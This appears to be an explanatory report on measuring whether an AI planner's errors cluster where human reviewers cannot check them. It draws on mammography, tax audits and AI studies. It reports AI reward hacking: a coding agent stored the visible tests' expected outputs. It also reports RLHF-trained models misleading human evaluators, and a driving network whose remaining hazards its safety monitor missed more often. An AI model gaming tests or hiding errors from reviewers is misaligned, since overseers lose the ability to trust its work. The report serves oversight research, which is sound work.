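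Someone looking for rare errors needs to know how often a second expert confirms the rarer verdict, which here was that a criticism was incorrect. If both scientists gave that verdict about equally often, the figures imply that when one gave it, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. Errors in approved plans are also rare, so the company should expect many of the reported errors to come from only one of its experts.

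The measurement could count only the errors that both experts report. Kim and colleagues made a similar choice for a benchmark of AI reviewers, which gives credit for finding a human criticism only if two scientists both rated it correct, significant and well supported. This strict rule suits a benchmark, which needs an answer key that few people would dispute. In a measurement of clustering, however, it would discard many of the errors that are hardest to see, which are the ones most likely to lie in the engineers' blind spots. Counting every error that either expert reports would include more false alarms.

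The experts should record their verdicts separately, then exchange evidence about the plans they disagree on. Many disputes will end when one expert shows the other the replica's statistics. Others will be about the definition of an error, such as whether ten minutes of downtime counts. The company should settle such questions in writing before the experts start, and apply the same rules to B's errors and the reference errors. It also helps to ask the experts separately whether a plan would fail and how much the failure would matter, because the scientists agreed much more often about correctness than about significance.

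The written rule can change the count greatly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to look for errors in clinical notes that other AI systems had written, then had a panel of two models try to refute each suspected error. When they tested one of these models and changed only its instructions, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. They also gave a physician on their team 21 suspected errors that the panel had confirmed and 9 that it had rejected, shuffled and unlabeled. The physician upheld 20 of the 21, but also judged all 9 rejected ones to be genuine failures. If the physician had reviewed only the confirmed errors, the researchers would not have learned that the panel's strict standard excluded others that a doctor would count.

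If some disagreement remains, the company can report a range. Suppose that, among the 946 approved plans in the random sample, the experts agree on 34 errors and remain divided over another 24. The company would then estimate between 340 and 580 undetected errors, and a miss rate between 39% and 52%. With a miss rate of 22% on the reference errors, the clustering ratio is between 1.8 and 2.4, so the dispute doesn't affect the conclusion that B's errors cluster.

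### Estimating what both experts missed

Two experts who examine the same plans separately can also estimate how many errors they have both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first expert finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second expert found half of the first expert's 40 errors. If the second expert also found half of all the errors, there must be 60:

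total ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. This estimate uses Mills's formula with the first expert's errors in place of the planted ones, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the plans contain another 40 errors that neither expert can see, perhaps because both learned the job from the same manuals. The true total is then 100, but the experts' records are the same as before, with 40 and 30 errors and 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60.

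Chang and Zhang show that such an estimate is a lower limit if each expert is at least as likely to find an error that the other found as one that the other missed. This is plausible for two experts with similar training, since both will tend to find the obvious errors. It may fail if one specialises in billing and the other in replication, because they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. Chang and Zhang recommend making a separate estimate within each specialism where the condition holds.

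In one example with 1,000 papers, the overlap between three AI reviewers implies that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44%. They may have found as few as 13%, because all three could have missed many more. Without assumptions about the reviewers, the only way to estimate how many they missed is to have human experts judge a random sample of the papers they didn't pick. This works in the example because an acceptable paper is defined as one the human experts would accept, so the experts can't be wrong. But a database consultant who checks a random sample of plans can be wrong, and the sample won't reveal errors that the consultant can't see.

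The estimate is especially misleading when the experts work alike. Litvak ran the general-purpose AI models three times on the same papers and found that the repeat runs caught no additional errors. Treating two of those runs as two experts would suggest that hardly any errors remained, although even the best system missed 29 of the 100 planted ones. Human reviewers overlap much less. In Kim and colleagues' study, only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. This may be partly because reviewers don't write down everything they notice.

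If the experts share the engineers' blind spots, the company will underestimate the clustering. Per 1,000 tasks, the engineers catch 54 of B's errors and miss 46, of which 4 are on checkable tasks and 42 on hard ones. Suppose the experts recheck every approved plan and find all 4 missed errors on checkable tasks but only half of those on hard tasks. The measured miss rate is then 25/79, or 32%, instead of 46%. If the company knows from planted errors that the engineers miss 22% of the reference errors, the clustering ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.4. If the experts find only a tenth of the missed errors on hard tasks, the ratio falls to 0.6, and the company would wrongly conclude that its engineers are unusually good at catching B's errors.

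When the reference errors come from human-written plans, the same experts must find those errors too, so their blind spots lower both miss rates. If the human errors are spread evenly over the tasks and the experts again find only a tenth of the missed errors on hard tasks, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean either that B's errors don't cluster or that the experts miss them too.

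### Evidence that doesn't rest on opinion

Whole professions can share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. Asking more physicists wouldn't have revealed the mistake. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley tested it in 1887 and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. So the company should prefer evidence that could prove all its experts wrong.

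The simplest check is to run the plan on a copy of the system. If the replica's reports slow down after the script deletes the index, the index was in use. But the test must include whatever the reviewers overlooked. A copy of the main server alone will run well without the index, and an afternoon's test won't include the billing run at the end of the month.

Later outcomes can reveal errors that a rehearsal doesn't, but only if somebody looks for them. Waiting for complaints is another form of verification bias. The company could instead pick approved plans at random three months after carrying them out and, for each plan, recalculate a few hundred bills it might have affected. It would need to keep enough records to tell which plan caused a mistake, since several plans may have changed the same system in the meantime.

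A formal check is a program that tests whether a plan obeys an exact rule, such as that no step uses a table that an earlier step deleted. It can check every plan without sampling, and it applies the rule the same way every time. But it finds only the kinds of error that somebody has thought to write a rule for. Once the company has a reliable rule, it should also add that rule to the ordinary review, which will remove the blind spot instead of only measuring it.

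None of this settles whether a new rota is fair to the night staff, or whether a set of experiments supports the conclusion an AI research agent drew from it. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy, because they lack clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about them. They call tasks with clear criteria, such as proving a theorem, crisp. For fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also unreliable, they propose two substitutes for the missing ground truth.

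One option is to use tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't. The company could ask junior engineers to review B's replication plans and treat a replication specialist's verdicts as correct. This would show whether B's errors cluster in the juniors' blind spots, and whether a new way of reviewing helps them miss fewer errors. The design is practical because the company can repeat it with many juniors and only one specialist. But the company would have to assume that what holds for juniors on these plans also holds for senior engineers on plans that no specialist can judge. That assumption may be wrong if B's training rewarded it for convincing senior engineers, because its remaining errors would then be the ones they miss.

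The other substitute is research finished after the model's training data ends. The answer is known, but the model can't have learned it in training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from a half-finished project and comparing what the agents do with what the researchers did next. A company could do the same with migrations its engineers recently completed. The planner's search tools must be restricted so that it can't look up the answer, much as Kim and colleagues blocked their AI reviewers from websites that carried the published papers and reviews.

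Finished projects also have drawbacks. They usually show that one approach worked, not that a different one would have failed, so an expert may still have to judge a plan that departs from what the engineers did. Each new model also tends to have more recent training data, which leaves fewer projects to use. For some experiments on how well training carries over to harder tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data, which makes more projects available. But a company that wants to measure whether B's errors cluster needs B's own errors, and a weaker model may make different ones.

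## Comparing error rates where reviewers can and cannot see

The company can use seeded tasks and held-out experts to measure how often planner B errs, including when the engineers notice nothing. It can then compare B's error rate on tasks the engineers can check with its error rate on tasks they can't. B errs on 5% of the checkable tasks and 30% of the hard-to-check ones, a ratio of 6. Planner A errs on 10% of both, a ratio of 1.

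This comparison needs no reference errors, so nobody has to argue about which errors belong in the set. It supplies one part of the covariance between the planner's errors and the reviewers' misses. With two groups of tasks, the covariance is

share of checkable tasks × share of hard-to-check tasks × difference in error rates × difference in miss rates

For B the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.024, the same as before. If the engineers missed the same share of errors in both groups, the covariance would be zero, even though B errs six times as often in one group as in the other. The evaluator therefore has to make sure that errors are harder to detect in one group than in the other.

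### Sorting the tasks first

The evaluator should sort the tasks by whether the engineers can check them, before anyone looks at B's errors. For each kind of task, the evaluator notes which servers and records the engineers can open and how long they have to review, then plants errors to confirm that they miss more in the tasks classed as uncheckable. Sorting tasks is better than sorting finished plans, because B could affect the sorting of plans by writing a confusing one for a checkable task.

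Sorting mistakes usually pull the ratio towards 1. If they swap 50 of the 200 hard-to-check tasks with 50 checkable ones, B's error rates become 23.8% and 6.6%, and the ratio falls from 6 to 3.6. Experts who share the engineers' blind spots will also lower the ratio.

The review log shows the kinds of task in which the engineers have caught B's errors. Because the engineers can't catch an error that B didn't make, calling those kinds checkable and the rest uncheckable would partly sort the tasks by how often B errs, which is what the evaluator is trying to compare.

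The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a planner does ten tasks of each of 100 kinds. It has a 10% chance of error on every task, and reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each error, so its errors don't cluster in their blind spots. On average, reviewers catch at least one error in about 40 of the kinds. Counting both caught and missed errors, the planner errs on about 17% of tasks in those kinds and about 5% in the other 60. An evaluator who sorted the kinds by whether reviewers had caught any errors in them would conclude that the planner errs about three times as often where reviewers can see, although its chance of error is the same for every kind.

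Sorting by the share of B's errors that the engineers missed is also circular, because it guarantees a high miss rate in the "blind spots". The evaluator can use old review records if they cover errors made by other planners or by humans.

### Tasks that are hard to do and hard to check

A correct sort can still mislead, because tasks that are hard to check are often hard to do as well. Planner C works on 1,200 tasks. It errs on 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not the engineers can check them. In this table, "hard" means hard to plan:

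| | Checkable tasks | Uncheckable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 errors in 800 (5%) | 5 errors in 100 (5%) |
| Hard | 30 errors in 100 (30%) | 60 errors in 200 (30%) |
| All | 70 errors in 900 (7.8%) | 65 errors in 300 (21.7%) |

The crude ratio, which ignores difficulty, is 21.7/7.8, or 2.8. The ratio is 1 among both easy tasks and hard tasks, so the ratio adjusted for difficulty is also 1. C errs more on uncheckable tasks only because a larger share of them are hard.

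The crude ratio describes what the reviewers are exposed to. If they miss 10% of errors on checkable tasks and 70% on uncheckable ones, they miss about 53 of C's 135 errors, compared with about 34 if the same number of errors were spread evenly over the tasks. About 19 more flawed plans get past them, so the company should use the crude figures to decide which work to give C. Similarly, Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital whose clinicians and AI model fail together on certain kinds of case should use the model only on other kinds.

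The adjusted ratio helps show whether C's errors are related to reviewability itself. A ratio of 1 suggests that C would err just as often if the engineers could check everything, and that its developers should work on hard tasks in general. A ratio well above 1 at equal difficulty would give the company reason to examine how it trained C. Such a ratio could arise if training on flawed human supervision produces errors where the supervision was flawed, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

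Adjusting for task difficulty can also reveal clustering that the crude ratio hides. Planner D errs on 4% of easy checkable tasks and 20% of hard ones, and on 8% of easy uncheckable tasks and 40% of hard ones. If 600 of its 900 checkable tasks are hard but only 50 of its 300 uncheckable tasks are, its crude error rates are 14.7% on checkable tasks and 13.3% on uncheckable ones. The crude ratio is 0.9, although D errs twice as often on uncheckable tasks of the same difficulty.

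### Shared difficulty in mammography

Breast screening shows how much a machine's errors can cluster in human readers' blind spots when both find the same cases hard. Here, an error is a cancer the machine misses, and the blind spots are the cancers human readers would usually miss.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms, with and without an early computer aid. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The researchers defined the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the aid. The aid correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that fewer than half the readers missed, but only 4 of the 15 that at least half missed. It missed 73% of these difficult cancers, about four times the 18% it missed among the easier ones.

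The readers also did much worse on the difficult cancers. That follows from the definition of difficulty for the readers, but not for the aid, whose output wasn't used to sort the cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing line after seeing the results, but an older division gives a similar picture. The aid missed 4 of the 40 cancers that radiologists had caught at the original screening and 11 of the 20 that they had missed. The exact ratios shouldn't be applied to ordinary screening, because the numbers are small and the researchers who assembled the set deliberately mixed easy and difficult cancers.

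The gap is smaller for newer AI. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 729 women with cancer whose previous screening two radiologists had reported as normal. Experts reviewed the earlier images and classed about a quarter of the cancers as missed, meaning that they were visible and the radiologists should have acted on them. One AI model failed to detect 17.0% of the missed cancers and 10.5% of the rest, and another failed to detect 20.2% and 12.7%. Both models' failure rates were about 1.6 times as high for the missed cancers. The first model also found about 89% of the cancers that the experts couldn't see on the earlier images even in hindsight, so the models were probably reading the later images. If so, the results show that cancers radiologists once missed remain somewhat harder for AI to detect, but they don't show how many the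 AI would have caught at the earlier screening.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to find out what made these cancers hard. Small size didn't fully explain it, because the first model missed 11.8% of the smallest cancers but 17.0% of those the radiologists had overlooked. Difficulty in locating the cancer, measured by how closely two radiologists agreed on its position, didn't fully explain it either. The model missed more of the overlooked cancers than of the others both where the two agreed best (13.7% against 6–8%) and where they agreed least (21.4% against about 15%). Some other difficulty may account for the remaining gap. Earlier work that Jiang and colleagues cite found that overlooked cancers closely resemble normal images in overall texture.

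The researchers trained these models on cancers confirmed by biopsy and on normal images, not on radiologists' approval. A planner can therefore have a crude ratio well above 1 even if its developers never rewarded it for passing review.

### Measuring difficulty and adjusting for it

The simplest adjustment is stratification, which means comparing error rates on checkable and uncheckable tasks at each level of difficulty, as in the table for planner C. To get one overall rate for each group, the evaluator weights each level's error rate by the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Three quarters of C's tasks are easy, so its adjusted error rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30%, or 11.25%, in both groups.

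Two difficulty levels may be too few. Suppose the planner errs on 20% of moderately hard tasks and 40% of very hard ones. If very hard tasks make up a quarter of the hard checkable tasks and three quarters of the hard uncheckable ones, the error rates for these two groups are 25% and 35%. The ratio is 1.4, entirely because of difficulty. Using more levels reduces this problem but leaves fewer errors in each level.

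Regression lets the evaluator use difficulty as a continuous score and adjust for other features at the same time. A basic version is

log odds of an error = a + b × U + c × difficulty

where U is 1 for uncheckable tasks and 0 for checkable ones. The evaluator fits a, b and c to the data, and e^b is the odds ratio between uncheckable and checkable tasks of equal difficulty. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), researchers used this kind of adjustment to study AI agents that check their own work. After they adjusted for the task and the underlying model, agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks had lower odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next one. The odds ratio was 0.82 for each standard deviation of checking. The researchers were careful to say "if this association is causal", because adjustment only removes the influence of what somebody has measured.

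The basic equation also assumes that checkability matters equally at every level of difficulty. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed a study that had found no significant overall effect of a computer aid on readers, allowing the effect of difficulty to be nonlinear and to depend on the reader's skill. They found that the aid raised the detection of easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers and lowered the detection of difficult ones by 14.5 points among the 6 most skilled. These effects may be exaggerated because the researchers used the same data to define the groups and to measure the effects. But opposite effects could cancel out in a planner's average too, so an evaluator should examine each difficulty level before reporting one adjusted ratio.

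Both methods need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the planner's own errors. If approval-based training has left B bad at uncheckable tasks, an evaluator who measures difficulty by B's failures will label those tasks hard, and adjusting for difficulty will then hide the clustering. Asking B to rate the difficulty doesn't work well either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of economics exam tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models could pick out the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded.

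One alternative is to estimate difficulty from features of the task itself. Zhou and colleagues based their difficulty ratings on features such as the number of carries in an addition and the number of letters in an anagram. A company could similarly count the systems a migration touches. However, people and models don't always find the same things hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in word puzzles, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easily. Models agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with human solvers, though the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

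Other planners are therefore probably the best gauge of how hard a task is for a planner, provided they weren't trained on these reviewers' verdicts. The evaluator gives each task to several of them and uses their average error rate as the measure of the task's difficulty. If they were trained on the verdicts of other reviewers with the same blind spots, they will do badly on the same uncheckable tasks as B, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the clustering they share with B. A planner trained on whether its plans worked when run would be a better gauge than one trained on anyone's approval.

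### Changing only what the reviewer can check

An evaluator can avoid measuring difficulty by giving the planner two versions of one task that differ only in what the reviewer can check. In the index task, the evaluator tells the planner in one version that the engineers will see the replica's statistics, and in the other that they will see only the main server's. The planner's own access must stay the same in both, because giving it the replica's statistics too would make the task easier to do as well as easier to check.

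Suppose B works on 200 such pairs. It errs in both versions of 30, only in the uncheckable version of 24, and only in the checkable version of 10. Its error rate is therefore 27% on uncheckable versions and 20% on checkable ones, a ratio of 1.35. Some differences within pairs will be due to chance. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, when two agents running the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If checkability made no difference, such differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about 2.4% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) also uses for matched pairs of problems.

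Matched tasks show only whether B responds to what it believes the reviewers can see. If training has made B prone to index errors because reviewers seldom noticed them, B will make them equally often in both versions. A ratio of 1 on matched tasks therefore doesn't rule out clustering caused by training, and the evaluator still needs to compare different kinds of task.

In coding experiments, it can be hard to separate checkability from difficulty. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked features one at a time, but not a hidden set that checked the same features in combination. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed hidden ones. In the most blatant case, an agent that was asked to write a compiler stored the expected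 outputs of the visible tests in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of "reward hacking", meaning that an agent does well on the test without doing what its developer wants. They argue that a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests, because the hidden tests add no requirements. That is right, but an honest agent of limited skill could also fail the hidden tests, because making features work together is harder than making each one work alone.

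In a follow-up experiment, the agents saw some tests of combined features, while the hidden tests stayed the same. For a database program, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9, which suggests the agents could already do the work but lacked a reason to. For a compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and for several other programs it hardly moved, perhaps because combining the features was hard. The gap also depends on the visible score, so comparing the hidden scores directly would have been cleaner. Even so, the experiment distinguishes a lack of incentive from a lack of ability better than the original gap does.

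### When only caught errors are on record

All these comparisons require the planner's true error rate, but many companies have only a log of the errors reviewers caught. Tax authorities have the same problem, since an audit reveals only the evasion the examiner finds. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) addressed it by modelling the violation and its detection together.

In the simplest version, let p be the chance that the planner errs on a task, which depends on the task's features, and q the chance that the assigned reviewer would catch the error, which depends on the reviewer. Then

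chance that the log shows an error = p × q

chance that the log shows no error = 1 − p × q

The second case includes both sound plans and plans with undetected errors. The evaluator chooses formulas that link p to the task and q to the reviewer, then finds the coefficients that make the whole log most probable. Feinstein's later paper, *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), extends the model to examiners who find only part of the evasion on a return.

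The method depends on differences between reviewers. Suppose the company assigns each plan to one engineer at random, and on hard-to-check tasks a senior engineer reports errors in 9% of B's plans while a junior one reports them in 3%. Both receive the same mix of plans, so the senior engineer must catch three times the share of errors that the junior one does. If the company gave the senior engineer the riskiest plans instead, part of the difference would come from the plans, and the model would have to account for that.

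The basic model also counts every reported error as real, so it doesn't allow for false alarms. It makes the same independence assumption as the covariance formula, applied here to tasks with the same recorded features. Feinstein shows how to relax the independence assumption, but doing so requires estimating even more from the same data.

The planner's absolute error rate is the hardest thing to estimate. A log with recorded error rates of 9% and 3% is consistent with a planner that errs on 10% of tasks and a senior engineer who catches 90% of the errors, but equally with a planner that errs on 30% and a senior engineer who catches 30%. Feinstein gives a version of the model in which only the product of the average error rate and the average catch rate can ever be known. Other versions estimate the two rates separately, but those estimates depend on the assumed shape of the formulas.

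This weakness affects the comparison between checkable and uncheckable tasks. Suppose the senior engineer also reports errors in 4.5% of B's plans for checkable tasks. An evaluator who assumes that this engineer catches 90% of errors everywhere will estimate error rates of 5% for checkable tasks and 10% for uncheckable ones, a ratio of 2. But if the engineer catches only 30% of errors on the uncheckable tasks, the rates are 5% and 30%, a ratio of 6.

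In Feinstein's analysis of US tax audits from the 1980s, examiners found about half of the evasion on average. The best examiners' estimated detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the statistical model. Feinstein suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to determine their detection rate more precisely. The company could do this by planting errors in the senior engineer's plans, separately for checkable and uncheckable tasks.

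The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used the method to estimate how much tax people fail to report. The correction raised the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing what caused the undetected part, and in July 2025 the IRS said it was developing a new method with an outside group.

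The IRS acknowledges in a technical paper that the correction depends largely on what the top examiners can detect, and that even they may miss income from offshore accounts and partnerships. Likewise, if all the engineers look only at the main server, we can't compare them in the log to estimate how many index errors they missed.

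## Testing whether training moves errors into blind spots

Planner B errs six times as often on tasks the engineers can't check as on tasks they can, but a single measurement can't show whether training caused this. B may have had the same pattern before its developers trained it on anyone's approval. To find out, the company has to compare versions of B.

### Two experiments

In a fixed-reviewer comparison, the company keeps the reviewers the same and changes the planner. An early and a late version of B work on the same tasks. The company mixes their plans and gives them to the same engineers, with the same tools and the same time per plan, without saying which version wrote each plan. It can't reuse old verdicts on the early version's plans, because the engineers may have changed since then. No engineer should review two plans for the same task, because reading one would help with the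 other. The company uses seeded tasks or held-out experts to determine which plans contain errors.

The late version lets through more errors only if its miss rate has risen by a larger factor than its error rate has fallen. For example, if B's error rate halves, the miss rate has to more than double.

The miss rate can rise because training removed the errors that engineers notice, or because it made errors harder to notice. To tell these apart, the company can also calculate the miss rate on only the tasks where the planner erred both before and after training. Planner A's five rounds of training raised its miss rate from 22% to 51% only by removing errors. The engineers would have missed 51% of the remaining errors before training too, so the miss rate on those tasks would not change. If it did rise, training would have changed the errors or how the plans present them.

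Neither figure shows that training on approval was the cause. Any training may fix the easy tasks first, and those are often easy to check too. The company can test this by training another version of B for just as long on whether its plans worked when run. If the miss rate rises as much for that version, training on approval isn't the cause.

In a changed-view experiment, the company changes what the reviewers can see and watches whether the errors follow. Suppose B deletes a needed index in 30 of every 1,000 tasks and omits a necessary job in another 30. Its developers train two copies from the same starting point, on the same tasks and for the same time. Engineers who see only the main server judge one copy's plans, and engineers who also see the replica's statistics judge the other's. This table gives invented error counts for the first copy and three possible results for the second:

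| Errors per 1,000 tasks | Deleted indexes | Omitted jobs |
|---|---|---|
| B before the experiment | 30 | 30 |
| Copy judged without the replica's statistics | 26 | 26 |
| Copy judged with them, if only visible errors fall | 6 | 26 |
| Copy judged with them, if errors move | 6 | 44 |
| Copy judged with them, if the view makes no difference | 26 | 26 |

If index errors fall to 6 and omissions stay at 26, training has removed errors that the engineers had become able to see. Omissions then make up 81% of the two kinds of error combined instead of 50%, even though their number is the same as in the other copy, so the company should compare counts as well as shares. If omissions rise to 44, errors have moved to where the engineers still can't see them. If both counts stay at 26, the planner hasn't responded to the change, perhaps because the training was too short.

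Even a rise to 44 wouldn't show that B intended to deceive anyone. If the better-informed engineers reject many plans with long clean-up sections, training would favour shorter plans, which leave out more jobs. The errors would then move even if B had no information about what the engineers can see. A planner that had this information and used it to choose its errors could produce the same counts. If the errors didn't move, that wouldn't rule out a hidden aim either, since a planner with one might keep making the same errors if the training never affected that aim.

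### A driving controller and its safety monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a fixed-reviewer comparison without any people. A neural network that drove a simulated car, saved at five stages of its training, stood in for the planner. A safety monitor stood in for the reviewer. It was a conventional program that detected obstacles by laser and braked if a crash seemed likely, and it stayed the same throughout.

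They tested every stage on the same 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random variations of each. The network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. To find which of the network's own crashes the monitor could prevent, the researchers then replayed the recorded drive and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor had been on from the start, a false alarm early in the trip might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard.

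| | Stage 2 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor, default traffic | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, default traffic | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, average of all traffic levels | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Without the monitor, the network drove much more safely at stage 5 than at stage 2. But the monitor's miss rate rose from 24% to 43%, which slightly more than cancelled the improvement in default traffic. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, the network and monitor together performed worse at stage 5 than at stage 2.

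Assuming that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes at stage 5 as at stage 2 would have led to a prediction of 0.107 crashes per km at stage 5, but the actual rate was 0.174. The company would make the same mistake if it multiplied a new planner's error rate by the miss rate it had measured for the old one.

The pattern wasn't steady. Between stages 1 and 2, the crash rate in default traffic almost halved, and the monitor still prevented 76% of crashes. Although the monitor's success rate was lower at stage 5, the complete system was safer than at stage 1 at every traffic level. An evaluator who compared only the first and last stages would have seen a clear improvement but missed that stage 2 was the best.

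The network apparently could not have learned to evade the monitor, because Terrosi and colleagues mention training with the monitor's alerts only as a future experiment. They think the network learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help, and that the hazards it still created were harder for the monitor to detect. A planner could likewise become harder to review even if nobody trained it on a reviewer's verdicts.

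The experiment used an immature driver that still crashed about every 3.4 km at stage 5 without a monitor. The monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, whereas on a real road sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that such a reversal can happen, but say it doesn't show how common reversals are. Measuring that would require repeating the training many times.

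### People checking a language model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early result with human reviewers. They compared small, now old language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On QuALITY, a set of reading questions, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 engineering and computer science students.

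Collecting human verdicts at every training step would have been too expensive, so the researchers used substitutes. For QuALITY, they trained one model to predict people's judgements of such arguments and another to predict which chatbot answers people generally prefer. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Human evaluators then judged the results.

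Wen's team calls the share of wrong outputs that people accepted the "false positive rate", which is the same as the miss rate:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, predicted judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

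The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, so training can't have raised the rates merely by removing easy questions from the set. The share of all outputs that people approved also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models were barely more accurate.

Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained version as the original. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY with both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained version, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't depend on a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and people accepted those models' errors far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not training in general,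 made the errors harder to catch.

The wrong answers changed recognisably after training. Before, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. These programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

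Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut the QuALITY passages very short during training. In about 86–88% of cases, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The models that supplied the reward didn't see the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

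Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY training with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy improved little. But it didn't fall while the reward rose, which is what had happened when they reran the original code. The original result therefore seems fragile for reasons beyond the missing text.

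The replication showed that better training made the model more accurate, but it didn't include the human evaluation. The model is now right 72% of the time, and nobody has tested whether people miss a larger share of its remaining errors than they did before training.

The programming result is less doubtful. The software also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of their article, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The original researchers reply in the same version that such truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long text.

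The QuALITY figures are therefore weak evidence about well-run training. They are stronger evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right from wrong, as when B and its engineers all looked only at the main server. The shortened passages also make intent a less likely explanation. If the model usually couldn't have known the right answer during training, it can't have been learning to hide answers it knew.

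*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after training on human feedback, a model got more top ratings from evaluators but also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. This is a reason to expect evaluators to miss a larger share of errors after such training, but the study didn't measure how many they missed.

### Changing the tests that reward a model

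A changed-view experiment takes much less work when a program does the judging than when human reviewers do, because the verdicts have to guide two whole training runs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks for the same 400 steps. Zhang rewarded one set of copies for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times and chose the main analyses in advance.

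The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the tests. But wrong programs that passed the original tests did not become more common after the first steps of training, and the untrained model had already produced the same ones. On new tasks, the copies trained with more tests ended only 0.2 percentage points ahead, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

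So the weak tests let existing errors survive, and the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit those tests. These errors didn't increase in two other small models either. Zhang could predict where the errors would be before any training by sampling programs from the untrained model and seeing which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. A company could do the same with a new planner by having both its ordinary reviewers and a held-out expert review some of the planner's first plans. Training on ordinary approval is likely to leave in place the errors that only the expert catches.

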